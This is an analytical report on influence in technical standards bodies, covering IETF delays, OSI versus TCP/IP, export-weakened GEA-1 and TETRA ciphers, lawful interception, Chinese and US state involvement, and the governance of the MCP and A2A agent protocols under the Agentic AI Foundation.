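Simcoe begins with a model in which every member of a committee sponsors a proposal. The sponsor of the best one offers the other members concessions, and the committee adopts it only if everyone accepts. Some delay is useful because the proposals improve over time. The committee waits too long if the winner both gains a private benefit, such as royalties or a head start, and cannot fully compensate the losers. Each potential loser then has a reason to hold out in the hope that its own proposal will win.

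To test this, Simcoe used 2,601 drafts submitted to 249 working groups between 1993 and 2003. He measured commercial stakes with what he calls the "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on a group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net (with adjustments for other countries) in the year before a draft was submitted.

A simple comparison would be misleading, because commercially important topics may also be technically harder. Simcoe therefore used a control group. The IETF publishes informational and experimental documents through the same process as its standards but does not endorse them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If hard topics slow everything down, they should delay these documents too. In simplified form, his equation is:

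T = αS + βC + τ(S × C) + other factors

T is the number of days from a draft's first version to its last, S is 1 for a standard and 0 for other documents, and C is the percentage of commercial participation. The coefficient β measures delays that affect both kinds of document, and τ is the extra delay for standards with each one-point increase in C.

For example, suppose one group's list is 60% commercial and another's is 90%. Unendorsed documents take 550 days in the first group and 570 in the second, while standards take 600 and 854. Standards take 254 days longer in the more commercial group, but unendorsed documents also take 20 days longer there. Subtracting those 20 days leaves 234, and dividing by the 30-point difference in commercial share gives a τ of 7.8 days per percentage point.

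Simcoe's main estimate was also 7.8 days per percentage point. Commercial participation rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies nearly eight extra months for a typical standard, when the average standard took 774 days. The estimate fell to 5.4 days when he compared only documents from the same working group. It rose to 12.3, with a wide margin of error, when he corrected for drafts switching between the two tracks. The size of the delay is therefore less certain than its existence.

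The study does not identify which companies gained, but it suggests that academic and non-profit authors were at a disadvantage. Standards with such an author took about five months longer, after the same adjustment for unendorsed documents. Simcoe suggests that these authors had less to trade because they could not offer patent licences or support a company's proposal in another group. This result is less secure because the delay shrank to three months and lost statistical significance in the comparison within working groups.

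For premise 2, the main limitation is that Simcoe measured commercial stakes, not concentration. A mailing list with one dominant company and a list with 20 equal ones could have the same commercial percentage. He also measured how long decisions took, not whose text went into the standard. He expects large inequalities among members to lead to quick decisions in favour of the strongest, so a committee may be fast because one member dominates it, or slow because several companies are strong enough to hold out.

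### Why OSI lost to TCP/IP

Influence over a standard's text matters little if nobody uses the standard, as the contest between the OSI network protocols and TCP/IP showed.

The first dispute was over how networks should carry data. In 1975, an international group of researchers proposed a design based on datagrams, packets that travel independently. IBM and the European telephone monopolies preferred virtual circuits, which set up a connection first, like a telephone call, and better suited their existing businesses. The proposal went to the ITU committee for telephone and telegraph standards. According to IEEE Spectrum's *OSI*, a history of the contest, telecom engineers dominated the committee and rejected the design as too risky and untested. A year later, the committee published a standard that used virtual circuits.

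This case supports premise 2 more clearly than the others. One industry filled the committee, which chose the design that suited that industry. The engineers' stated objection may still have been sincere, since the researchers' design was new.

Many of the researchers regrouped at ISO, which began work on OSI in 1977, partly to help other companies compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. IBM also took part. In an account published 30 years later, John Day, a member of the US delegation, recalled that IBM's representatives exploited the delegates' quarrels and "played them like a violin". That is one participant's memory, but the standard did include both datagrams and virtual circuits, a compromise with the telecom engineers that made OSI larger and more complex.

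In 1988, the US Department of Commerce required OSI in all computers that federal agencies bought after August 1990. But by the mid-1990s TCP/IP had won. Anyone could implement it for free, while equipment makers had to buy paper copies of the OSI standards from ISO. The US military had also paid researchers to build TCP/IP into popular operating systems, and in 1983 it made its own contractors switch.

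IEEE Spectrum puts much of the blame on OSI's open and slow committees. Chiappa (2013), writing on an internet history mailing list, found the account largely accurate but thought it put too much weight on the process and that TCP/IP's head start in users was a major advantage. Bucknall and colleagues add that the IETF expected working implementations alongside its proposals, whereas the OSI committees tried to complete their specifications first.

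TCP/IP became the standard that people used instead of OSI, even though its development was more concentrated. Two engineers, Vint Cerf and Robert Kahn, directed its early development within a small community of military research contractors, while OSI had hundreds of engineers and delegates from many countries.

### Do consensus and expertise explain the results better?

Standards bodies have rules to stop any one company from dictating the text. Baron and Kanevskaia note that openness, transparency and decisions by consensus seem to count against claims of undue influence by Chinese companies. Nottingham, a longtime IETF participant, explains that standards bodies use consensus mainly to avoid the gaming and politics of voting. Under consensus, ten engineers from one employer should not be able to overrule one sound objection. On this view, large companies succeed because they employ people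 who understand the technology, and the size of their delegations matters little.

Huawei's failure to win the 5G data channels fits this explanation, as does a 1992 episode at the IETF. The internet's architecture board favoured a protocol derived from OSI as the basis for a new addressing system, but participants revolted and the board could not impose its choice. IEEE Spectrum attributes the revolt to prejudice against OSI. Crocker (2013), who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, disagrees. He thought the protocol had a reasonable chance, and recalls that people were angry at the board for choosing before the community had finished its evaluation.

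But consensus also lets participants block or delay a proposal, and a large company can afford to do so for longer than a university researcher with one grant. At the IETF, consensus is usually understood to require well over 51% support. The steering group reviews the chair's judgement of whether a proposal has reached consensus, and participants can appeal, but large companies hold a disproportionate share of the chair positions.

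Simcoe cites a 2008 study by Aija Leiponen which found that a company's position in a network of alliances was correlated with the success of its proposals to a standards body. This tests premise 2 more directly than any count of attendance, but it does not prove that alliances cause success, since companies with good proposals may attract more allies.

Expertise is not independent of commercial interests. In the 5G contest, companies supplied much of the evidence about the codes they preferred. *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, by the Chinese blogger 阿米尔C, quotes a comparison of decoding delays from the debate. Huawei's figure for polar codes and Qualcomm's figure for LDPC were both 16 microseconds. Other companies could check such figures only if they had engineers with the time and knowledge to do it.

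Expertise probably explains more of companies' success than the number of people they send. That weakens the idea that a company can win by outnumbering other participants, but it is much weaker evidence that influence is widely shared, because the same few companies employ many of the experts. If expertise matters most, limiting each company's votes would achieve little, and paying independent engineers to take part might achieve more.

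### Which mechanisms could carry over to agent protocols

Motorola's power in GSM depended on its patents. Open-source projects offer some protection against this kind of power. The widely used Apache 2.0 licence, for example, includes a patent licence from each contributor, so a company cannot contribute code and then charge users for the patents that the code necessarily infringes. A company that contributed no code can still assert its patents.

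Equipment also mattered in the 5G contest, because manufacturers build decoders into chips and can waste years of work by backing the losing code. Agent protocols run in software, which is easier to change. A company therefore has less at stake in an argument over a message format, unless the format affects which company's service customers use.

The delays Simcoe found may not depend on patents. He estimated that the patent holdings of companies submitting drafts had a small and statistically insignificant effect on delay, although he warns that his measure was noisy. Commercial participation delayed application and transport protocols the most. In those areas, companies were adding new features and had proprietary products to protect. Agent protocols are in a similar position today, so their committees can expect similar conflicts.

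A company can benefit from a head start without patents or equipment, and this advantage may be stronger for agent protocols than it was for TCP/IP. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) distinguishes negotiating in a committee from following a leader. 3GPP and OSI negotiated in committees, whereas the Model Context Protocol (MCP) began with a leader, Anthropic, which could put a provision into the first version without persuading any competitor. Consensus rules don't protect outsiders at that stage.

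The need for others to adopt the specification limits a leader's power instead. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers can still depart from it. Competitors can also translate between protocols with a converter, another of Farrell and Simcoe's routes, or copy the open-source code and develop it separately. But because of network effects, the threat of a separate version is most credible from companies that already have many users.

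## How governments shaped telecom standards

Governments also advanced their own interests in telecom standards, and they did not always need many seats in the working groups to do so. Some secretly influenced a design, some openly required access for the police, some promoted their own companies' technology, and some restricted who could take part.

The evidence of a government's intent depends on the method it used. A law or a published rule is direct evidence. Secret influence leaves traces in the design, which researchers may not find for decades. State promotion of companies is the hardest to interpret, because a company with state support usually has commercial reasons for its proposals too.

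### Weakened encryption in mobile data and police radio

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret key. Someone without the key can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 64-bit key has about 17 million times as many. A cipher's nominal key length is the length given in its specification. Its effective key length reflects how much work an attacker has to do, and a design flaw can make it much shorter than the nominal length.

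GPRS, which added data services to GSM in the late 1990s, needed a new cipher. ETSI gave the job to its Security Algorithms Group of Experts (SAGE), which finished the design of GEA-1 in May 1998. ETSI's report on the *specification, evaluation and usage of the GSM GPRS Encryption Algorithm (GEA)* (1998) gives a key length of 64 bits. It also lists two design criteria that turned out to matter more: the cipher had to be "generally exportable" under the rules of the time, and as strong as that condition allowed. Leurent's *Cryptanalysis of GEA-1 and GEA-2* (2022) notes that France, for example, allowed companies to export encryption with 40-bit security.

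Six organisations worked on the GEA-1 cipher, with one team designing it and another evaluating it. ETSI kept the specification and the detailed evaluation confidential, so independent researchers could not repeat the checks until an anonymous source supplied the algorithm. *Cryptanalysis of the GPRS Encryption Algorithms GEA-1 and GEA-2* (Beierle, Derbez and colleagues, 2021) showed that the cipher's effective key length was 40 bits.

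The weakness in GEA-1 came from how the cipher processed its key at the start. To test whether this could be an accident, the researchers tried a million start-up procedures of the same general type. According to Leurent, the worst of them preserved 55 bits at the step where GEA-1 preserved 40. Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *A backdoor in mobile phone encryption from the 90s still exists* (2021) cites one of the researchers as saying that such a coincidence was about as likely as picking all six German lottery numbers twice in a row. The team found no sign of the same deliberate weakness in the cipher's successor, GEA-2, although GEA-2 was not much more secure.

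ETSI did not dispute the main finding. "We followed export control regulations that limited the strength of GEA-1," a spokesperson said in a statement quoted in TechSpot's *New report finds early cellphone encryption algorithm was intentionally weakened by design*. The design criteria, the experiments and this admission are strong evidence that government rules weakened GEA-1. They do not establish that any government asked ETSI to hide the weakness, or that an intelligence agency used it.

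The second case is TETRA, a radio standard for police, emergency services, armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure. According to Davis (2023), in *Five TETRA vulnerabilities found, as full findings released*, ETSI standardised it in 1995 and over 100 countries have since used it. One of its ciphers, TEA1, takes an 80-bit key but compresses it to 32 bits before encryption, according to GCVE's *CVE-2022-24402*, an entry in a public vulnerability database. The Dutch security company Midnight Blue disclosed this in July 2023 after more than two years of research.

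| Cipher | Use | Nominal key length | Effective key length | Time until public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEA-1 | Mobile data over GPRS | 64 bits | 40 bits | 23 years (1998 to 2021) |
| TEA1 | Police and other professional radio | 80 bits | 32 bits | About 25 years (to 2023) |

ETSI (2023) again pointed to export controls, and added that it had specified TETRA's security "together with national security agencies", which confirms that governments were involved. According to *Encryption made for police and military radios may be easily cracked*, Brian Murgatroyd of ETSI's TETRA committee said that a 32-bit key was secure enough for most uses when SAGE designed the TEA1 cipher. Midnight Blue responded by breaking TEA1 on a consumer laptop from 1998.

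The two sides also disagree about whether to call the weakness a backdoor, which implies that someone put it there to allow secret access. According to Crypto Museum, one of TEA1's developers said that the key reduction was a condition of export approval and was plainly visible in the specification. But few people could read the specification. Murgatroyd told the journalist Kim Zetter in *Interview with the ETSI Standards Organization That Created TETRA "Backdoor"* that even the TETRA committee did not know about the reduced key until SAGE delivered the algorithm.

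*Cryptanalysis of TETRA Encryption Algorithms*, a later academic analysis, considers the term debatable but identifies a gap in ETSI's explanation. If export rules allowed only 32 bits, an openly 32-bit key would have satisfied them. The rules explain why TEA1 was weak but not why it appeared to be strong. The longer key may have helped governments that wanted to listen, or manufacturers that would have struggled to sell a 32-bit cipher to the police. It may also have been convenient, since all TETRA ciphers take keys of the same length.

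At least one government seems to have known about weak TETRA encryption long before most users did. A leaked American diplomatic cable from 2006 discussed a sale of Italian TETRA equipment to Iran and described the equipment's encryption as "less than 40-bits", according to Hackaday's *Did TETRA Have a Backdoor Hidden in Encrypted Police and Military Radios* (2023).

Both weaknesses were hard to remove. Mobile standards have barred GEA-1 from new phones since 2013, but the researchers still found it in current Android and iOS phones in 2021, according to Ruhr-Universität Bochum. By then it posed little danger, because most data travelled over 4G with additional encryption. For TETRA, ETSI issued revised standards in October 2022, and cryptographers recommend adding a separate layer of encryption between the radios. Researchers later found a reduced key in some versions of that layer too.

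In both ETSI cases, a few experts could decide how strong a cipher would be because nobody else was able to examine it. The attendance and contribution counts that researchers use would have missed their influence. For 3G, 3GPP handled export rules openly by putting the constraint in its written requirements, which iTecSpec's *General algorithm requirements* reproduces. Phones were to be free of export restrictions, and network equipment was to be exportable under the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement between governments on export controls. A buyer who read the requirements would at least know to ask how the constraint had affected security.

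### Two answers on wiretapping

Governments also asked for access openly, and some standards state what they wanted. In lawful interception, a telecom provider copies a specific person's communications and passes them to an agency legally authorized to receive them. Telephone companies had cooperated with the police in this way for decades, often because the law required it, and standards bodies turned the duty into common technical features. ETSI has a specification devoted to the requirements of law enforcement agencies, and 3GPP has its own interception specifications for mobile networks.

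ETSI's *Study on LI for Encrypted Electronic Communications Services (ECS)* (2026), an unfinished draft, illustrates what such requirements involve. The provider must be able to intercept all of a target's communications on its service without the target noticing. If two agencies are following the same person, neither should be able to detect the other. To prevent abuse, no single employee should be able to start an interception alone, the system should log every attempt, and auditors should be able to compare the provider's records with the agency's where the law requires it. ETSI adds that legislation, not the standard, determines when interception is legal.

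The IETF faced the same question in 1999. A working group was designing a standard for communication between the parts of a distributed telephone switch, and some participants asked whether the standard should support interception. The IETF had never added such a feature, so its leadership opened the question to everyone through a new mailing list called Raven. The leadership asked participants whether another organisation would do the work if the IETF refused, and whether the IETF might do it more securely and with a more reliable audit trail.

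Nearly 500 people subscribed to the mailing list, and about a tenth of them posted. Twenty-nine people then spoke at a plenary meeting in Washington. Some said governments had no right to wiretap at all. Others argued that somebody would build the feature anyway, and that the people who had developed the technology would do it best. In a show of hands, many opposed adding interception and few supported it, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained. A news report in ICIR's *Papers on the history of interactions*, a collection of documents on the IETF and public policy, described the debate as "grim".

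The IETF (2000) published its answer in May 2000 as RFC 2804. It would not consider requirements for wiretapping when writing its standards. It gave several reasons:

- National laws differ, and a body whose standards apply everywhere is the wrong place to implement them.
- A wiretap has to work without the sender's knowledge, so a system that includes one can guarantee privacy only as long as nobody uses it. The system is also less secure even when nobody does.
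- The feature would make protocols more complex, and complexity tends to create security flaws.
- Existing network tools could already intercept much of the unencrypted traffic, while no engineering solution would work if users encrypted their messages properly.

The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping was morally wrong, because its participants disagreed. It encouraged anyone who built interception tools to publish the designs so that others could look for flaws.

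Membership helps explain why the two bodies disagreed. ETSI's members include telecom operators, which need licences and can face penalties if they cannot carry out a lawful order, and its work on interception starts from what the agencies need. IETF participants formally represent only themselves, and no state has a vote there. But most of them worked in the private sector by then, and Fred Baker, the IETF's chair at the time of the decision, worked for Cisco. Cisco later published its own architecture for lawful interception in the IETF's document series. The IETF's leadership attached a note explaining that such designs were a matter for individual vendors, not for IETF standards.

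So the same company could sell interception equipment and work within a body that refused to standardise it. Legal duties and each organisation's reach probably mattered at least as much as who took part. The technologies also differed, since a telephone company controlled the switches that carried its customers' calls, whereas internet traffic crossed networks with many owners.

The refusal kept a ready-made access point out of the IETF's own protocols, but equipment makers and other standards bodies continued to support interception. Governments are still looking for a way to read encrypted communications. Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), notes that the European Commission planned to present a roadmap on the subject in 2026. In CERT.at's *Lawful access to encrypted data* (2026), a member of the EU's expert group asks why a power that governments established for the old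 telephone networks is so hard to recreate.

The IETF had warned that people would eventually use wiretapping tools for purposes their designers never intended, and later experience supports this part of its reasoning. *EU prosecutors demand*, from heise online, cites a major cyberattack on the interception systems of American providers. This harm is serious, but it has to be weighed against the crimes that lawful interception helped to solve. Agent protocols will raise a similar problem, because a function that lets an authority inspect or stop an agent could also help an attacker.

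### China's promotion of its own technology

Many governments have promoted particular standards. The United States paid for the development of TCP/IP and for a time required its agencies to buy OSI products. China's efforts have received more attention recently, partly because its government is closely involved. Kerry (2024) explains in *Small yards, big tents* that state agencies lead the country's standards system but industry does most of the drafting.

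According to Baron and Kanevskaia, China first tried to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, and the royalties that came with it, by developing alternatives at home. It later put more emphasis on getting Chinese companies to help write international standards.

WAPI, a Chinese security standard for Wi-Fi, belongs to the first phase. In 2003, the government announced that all Wi-Fi equipment sold in China would have to support it. Because part of the encryption was secret, foreign manufacturers would have needed to work with selected Chinese companies. China suspended the requirement in 2004 after objections from the US government and American chipmakers. Two years later, WAPI lost an international ballot at ISO and IEC to a rival security standard from the IEEE. The government's attempt to make WAPI compulsory is strong evidence of state intent, but the policy failed.

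TD-SCDMA, a 3G mobile technology, did better in China than abroad. The state-owned company Datang developed it with Siemens of Germany, and the ITU accepted it in 2000 as one of several 3G standards. When China issued its 3G licences in 2009, it assigned TD-SCDMA to China Mobile, the country's largest operator, and gave the other two operators licences for technologies in use abroad. The government could guarantee the standard a large market in China, where China Mobile built a huge network, but it could not do the same abroad, and hardly any foreign operators adopted the technology.

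New IP belongs to the second phase. In September 2019, Huawei, China Mobile, China Unicom and China's industry ministry asked an ITU advisory group to consider a new set of protocols for the internet. Teleanu points out that they did not submit an actual standard, which made the idea hard to assess. Documents about New IP described addresses of varying length, packets that carried instructions for the equipment along their route, and separate networks joined by gateways. New IP was also to include a way to shut off traffic, which Huawei said would let a network under attack send a stop request to the attacker's network.

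Critics objected that New IP would not work with existing equipment, that other groups were already addressing many of the same problems, and that some of its ideas had already failed commercially. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names and addresses, warned that equipment along the route could see exactly which user was doing what. Some critics also feared that designing the internet from the top down at the ITU, where governments are the members, would lead to governing it that way too.

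The ITU groups did not reach consensus, and the proposals were shelved. Huawei and its American research company, Futurewei, had also presented the ideas at the IETF. People there might have taken up some parts, but the proposers wanted to discuss the whole architecture. Parts of it reappeared later in an IETF draft from Futurewei, and some observers thought ITU proposals for a "polymorphic network" also resembled it.

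The ministry's name on the proposal proves that the state supported it, but not that the purpose was surveillance or control. Teleanu thinks the more likely aim was to give Huawei a head start in the market, and notes that internet providers can already identify users and cut them off. At about the same time, a group at ETSI was working on another replacement for the internet's protocols. That work had a similar compatibility problem but attracted far less criticism.

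### Facial recognition at the ITU

In 2019, China Telecom, a state-owned operator, proposed an ITU standard for facial recognition in video surveillance. Its example uses included finding criminal suspects, checking the identity of hotel guests and tracking a person through a shopping centre. Critics, mainly from European countries, said that the system could sort people by race, age and gender, and that the draft did not clearly prevent the sale of biometric data. They also argued that legislatures should decide when facial recognition was acceptable before engineers standardised it.

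The approval procedure affected the outcome. The proposal began in a fast approval process for technical documents. In June 2020, after several governments complained that it had policy implications, the ITU moved it to a process with stricter rules. The working party dropped it in April 2021.

This looks like a clear defeat, but it was not typical. Teleanu found 33 items with "surveillance" in their titles on the agendas of ITU study groups between 2017 and 2020, all led by editors from Chinese organisations:

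| Outcome by November 2021 | Items |
|---|---|
| Approved | 15 |
| Discontinued | 2 |
| Still under study | 16 |

The ITU approved 15 of the 17 items that had a final outcome. One approved standard describes searching large amounts of video for a person by face, clothing colour or build. Not all of the items dealt with identifying people, and approval does not mean that anyone used the standard. The proposal that made headlines failed, but related ones passed with much less attention.

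This suggests that consensus is a limited safeguard, because participants can stop a proposal only if somebody reads the document, understands the risk and turns up to object. Teleanu reports that Western companies had reduced their participation in the ITU's standards work, which left more room for Chinese companies. Outside the ITU, an ISO and IEC committee has also adopted over 100 standards for biometrics, some of which may raise the same surveillance problems.

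### Did the companies act for the state?

There are good reasons to suspect that Chinese companies served government aims. Several are state-owned, the government sets goals for standards work, and companies can receive incentives for submitting proposals. US officials have told Congress that Huawei's positions in standards bodies could help it secure standards that disadvantage American companies. Baron and Kanevskaia report complaints that state support gives Chinese companies an unfair advantage.

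Teleanu argues, however, that companies mainly want their technology recognised and sold abroad, and that Huawei could not risk losing large markets by promoting incompatible technology. Forming alliances is also ordinary; American participants used to complain that European countries voted as a bloc. But Teleanu could not interview any Chinese participants in standards work, so the interviews are better evidence of how others saw these companies than of what instructions the companies received.

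The two explanations are hard to tell apart in the contest over 5G codes. The Chinese companies ZTE and Xiaomi switched from LDPC to Huawei's polar codes, and government pressure may have been the reason. But the American company InterDigital switched too, and Chinese companies following a single plan would have had little reason to start on opposite sides.

Self-driving cars offer a clearer example of coordination. CATARC, a Chinese automotive research centre, led an ISO group on testing automated driving. In China, it brought together researchers and companies, including Huawei and the carmaker SAIC, to review proposals before they went to ISO and to deal with comments afterwards. By October 2021, the group's first draft standard, on terms and definitions, had reached a vote by all ISO members. Another Chinese proposal found no support, and experts from Japan and the UK reportedly led other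 drafts in the same group. Teleanu sees no sign that China misused its position. State coordination seems to have worked here by improving the proposals, which is harder to object to than pressuring voters.

In most of these cases, there is good evidence that the Chinese state supported the work but weak evidence that it dictated particular technical choices. Ownership alone is not enough to establish whether it did.

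### American export rules and standards meetings

In May 2019, the US Commerce Department added Huawei to its Entity List, which meant that anyone exporting American technology to the company needed a licence. The aim was to limit Huawei's access to technology, but the rule also discouraged American companies from taking part in standards work, because explaining technical details at a meeting could count as an export if a Huawei employee was in the room.

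The department's Bureau of Industry and Security saw the risk at once. Six days after the listing, it issued a temporary licence that covered work on 5G standards. It then changed the rules three times:

| Date | Change | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | Companies could share some less sensitive technology with Huawei in a "standards organization" | The definitions were unclear, and other listed companies attended too |
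| September 2022 | The exemption grew to include software, some encryption technology and most other listed companies | It did not cover companies under several other export restrictions |
| July 2024 | The same kinds of technology and software fell outside the export rules when companies shared them for standards work | It applied only to standards that were public or meant for publication |

CSIS's *Commerce Eases Export Controls on Standards-Setting Activities* explains that the 2022 rule also replaced the confusing definition of a standards organisation with a definition of standards-setting activity. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) said it wanted to make sure export controls did not "impede the leadership and participation of U.S. companies".

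In its 2024 rule, *Standards-Related Activities and the Export Administration Regulations*, the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that American companies had "stopped sharing information and data in international standards bodies". Standards bodies had also become less willing to meet in the United States. Since June 2020, the government had placed over 400 more entities under restrictions that the 2022 exemption did not cover, and companies still had to check who might be present. One organisation expected its lawyers to keep it out of any meeting that a listed company might attend. Another warned that companies shut out of a standards body might find security flaws and not disclose them.

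Standards bodies also struggled with the listing. In 2019, the IEEE and 3GPP issued statements on how they would deal with listed companies, but withdrew or reversed them after members objected. Baron and Kanevskaia point out that excluding companies departs from the principle of openness and could split international standards work. American efforts to counter Chinese influence could themselves look like state interference in private organisations.

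There is unusually good evidence of what the government intended, because it published both the restrictions and its reasons for relaxing them. The evidence of their effect is weaker. The agency had little reason to exaggerate the harm its own rules had done, but it relied heavily on comments from companies and standards organisations that wanted looser rules. It did not count the meetings American engineers missed or identify the proposals they failed to make.

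According to Teleanu, Chinese organisations' share of 3GPP's chairs and vice-chairs rose from 19% in 2017 to 36% in 2021, while the American share fell from 25% to 21%. The export rules may have contributed to this shift, but China's technology industry was growing anyway, so the figures do not establish whether they did. They do show that listing Huawei did not stop Chinese organisations from gaining leadership posts.

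By 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded that losing influence over standards was a much greater threat to national security than sharing less sensitive technology with listed companies. This judgement about premise 2, from a government with a great deal at stake, supports the idea that taking part in standards work matters. However, the agency did not identify any standard that had turned out differently because American companies were absent.

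## Who controls the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent

Technology companies or their employees hold all the seats on the bodies that decide what goes into MCP and A2A, and no government has one. Both projects publish their rules, so these decision rights are easier to count than influence in a telecom committee. An outsider may still persuade a maintainer, but formal rights determine who wins when people disagree.

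### From company projects to a shared foundation

David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers invented MCP at Anthropic and became its first lead maintainers. The project adopted formal governance rules in the summer of 2025. On 9 December, AAIF launched with MCP as one of its three founding projects. The others were goose, an agent from the payments company Block, and AGENTS.md, OpenAI's format for giving instructions to coding agents.

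Google launched A2A with more than fifty partners and gave it to the Linux Foundation two months later, in June 2025. IBM's competing protocol merged into it that August. A year later, A2A moved from the Linux Foundation's general portfolio into the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF), as Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) reported. By late October, AAIF's *Projects* listed ten hosted projects.

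A2A Protocol's *A New Chapter for A2A* (2026) describes the protocol as "protected from single-vendor constraints" in its new home. The Linux Foundation has some authority over its projects. For example, one of its companies, LF Projects, must approve any change to MCP's governance rules. But according to Forkast, the two protocols kept separate steering bodies, which still decide what the specifications contain.

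### MCP's lead and core maintainers

Model Context Protocol publishes the project's governance rules, and Model Context Protocol's *Contributor Ladder* explains how people move between roles:

| Role | How someone gets it | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor | By taking part in any way | Report problems and join discussions |
| Member | Two to three months of activity, sponsors and no objections | Propose changes to the specification's text |
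| Maintainer | Usually six months as a member, then approval by core maintainers | Run one area of the project and sponsor proposals |
| Core maintainer (six people) | Lead maintainers appoint or approve them | Vote on changes to the specification |
| Lead maintainer (two people) | The remaining lead chooses a successor when one leaves | Veto any decision, appoint and remove core maintainers, and propose changes to the governance rules |

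A newcomer to the Model Context Protocol can suggest a change in a public discussion, such as requiring every tool call to name the person the agent is acting for. Only members can submit new text for the specification, and becoming one requires the support of two members or maintainers from different organisations, or of one core or lead maintainer. The member then writes a formal proposal and finds a maintainer to sponsor it. The core maintainers, who meet every two weeks, vote on the proposal. A lead maintainer can veto a change they approve, though the project expects leads to explain their reasoning publicly.

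Lead maintainers serve for life, though Spahr-Summers has stepped down. In April 2026, Model Context Protocol (2026) announced that Den Delimarsky would join Soria Parra as the second lead. Delimarsky also works for Anthropic and co-wrote MCP's authorisation rules, but did not found the project. The project can revoke anyone's role for misconduct or long inactivity, but no rule lets anyone remove a lead maintainer for unpopular decisions.

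Only lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. Two thirds of the core maintainers must approve a change after a comment period of at least five days. This check is weakened by the leads' power to remove core maintainers who disagree with them. LF Projects provides an outside check, but it can only reject changes.

No company has a reserved seat because the Model Context Protocol project tied membership to individuals, partly to "prevent capture by any single organization". So an employer cannot simply replace its employee with someone more obedient. But the rule does not limit how many maintainers one company can employ, and Anthropic employs both leads and two of the six core maintainers. One of those two core maintainers is Peter Alexander, whose appointment appears in the *January MCP Core Maintainer Update*. The other is Paul Carleton, according to *AAIF's First Quarter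 Success Story* (Nalley, 2026). The remaining four work for other large technology companies, including Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and OpenAI.

Anthropic employees hold four of the eight posts. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of concentration, is therefore at least 3,125, about the same as if three organisations held equal shares. The index does not account for the veto, which only Anthropic employees hold.

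The project has some protection against conflicts of interest. Maintainers are supposed to put MCP's interests ahead of their employer's. A core maintainer who settles a dispute within a working group must come from a different organisation than the people involved. The rules contain no similar requirement for a lead maintainer's veto.

### A2A's eight companies

A2A gives seats to companies instead of individuals. A March 2026 copy of its governance file, from before the move to AAIF, describes an eight-seat steering committee with one seat each for Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM. Each company appoints an employee and can replace that person at any time, so it might remove a representative who votes against its wishes.

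The committee tries to reach consensus. If it has to vote, each of the eight companies has one vote and none has a veto. A meeting needs at least half of the representatives, and most decisions pass with a majority of those present, so if only four companies attend, three can decide for all eight. An electronic vote held outside a meeting needs five votes to pass.

Eight companies with equal shares give an HHI of 1,250, well below MCP's. Google and Anthropic each began as the only owner of their protocol, but Google has given up more formal control over A2A than Anthropic has over MCP.

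These seats were meant for a startup phase. The companies that hold them will decide whether anyone else gets a vote, because the committee is supposed to choose a permanent arrangement, such as elections. The new arrangement is due to take effect in December 2026, 18 months after the project began in June 2025, unless the committee picks another date.

### Seats at the AAIF

AAIF's governing board is responsible for strategy, the budget and membership policy, and its technical committee approves projects, according to Techzine. Those powers affect which protocols receive money and official backing, but AAIF does not edit either specification.

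Voting rights at AAIF depend on the tier a member joins. The dues below, from Agentic AI Foundation, are for organisations that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Dues | Governing board seats | Technical committee seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | 8 (one each) | 8 (one each) |
| Gold | $200,000 | 1 (shared) | 0 |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on size | 0 | 0 |
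| Associate (approved non-profits, universities and government bodies) | Free | 0 | 0 |

On 22 October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 members. EconoTimes' *Agentic AI Foundation Reaches 305 Members as Quarterly Counts Diverge* (2026) reports that the announcement gave both 58 and 60 as the number of new members that quarter. Only 58 fits the total, because the foundation had 247 members in August.

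The eight platinum members are AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, all American companies. They make up 2.6% of the 305 members and appoint eight of the nine directors. The other 297 members have one seat between them, and only gold members can vote for it. At least 29 gold members, counted from AAIF's announcements and board list, share that vote, though each pays more than half as much as a platinum member.

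Those percentages are based on the seats companies are entitled to fill. In July 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* listed no representative from Block, so platinum members held seven of the eight filled seats.

The charter caps the platinum tier at eight members, and the same eight companies have held the places since AAIF's launch. A ninth company cannot buy a guaranteed board seat unless one of them leaves or the board raises the cap. For AAIF's first three years, any platinum member that has contributed a project can veto raising the cap, other changes to the charter, new rules or policies, and the admission of more projects. Bucknall and colleagues name Anthropic, Block and OpenAI as the companies with this power. Google, which donated A2A to the Linux Foundation before AAIF existed, is not on their list.

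If the three years began at the launch, the veto expires in December 2028. Until then, any one of those three companies can block a change to the charter that everyone else on the board supports.

Some people also serve on several of these bodies. An MCP lead maintainer chairs AAIF's technical committee, whose co-chair is an MCP core maintainer from Microsoft. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is an MCP core maintainer and sits on both the technical committee and the board. Anyone who took a complaint about MCP to AAIF would therefore be dealing with some of the people who run MCP.

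Chinese companies have joined AAIF as gold members, the second tier. Huawei and Lenovo joined in February 2026 (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), Alibaba in August (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), and Ant Group in October. Gold members can take part in the election for their shared board seat, chair working groups, and meet AAIF's leaders once a year to discuss strategy, but they have no seats on the technical committee. If all four companies backed the same board candidate, they would cast no more than 14% of the gold votes.

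Huawei became a leading participant in 3GPP by sending many engineers and proposals. It cannot gain a vote on AAIF's technical committee that way, though its engineers can still contribute to MCP and perhaps become maintainers. Huawei may have more influence as a user of A2A, which it has made the standard connection between its phone assistant and the agents inside other companies' apps. Tencent is also using A2A to connect the messaging app WeChat to assistants from Huawei and other phone makers. A2A's maintainers have a practical reason to listen to companies that deploy the protocol so widely, whether or not those companies have a vote.

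### How other foundations and the IETF share control

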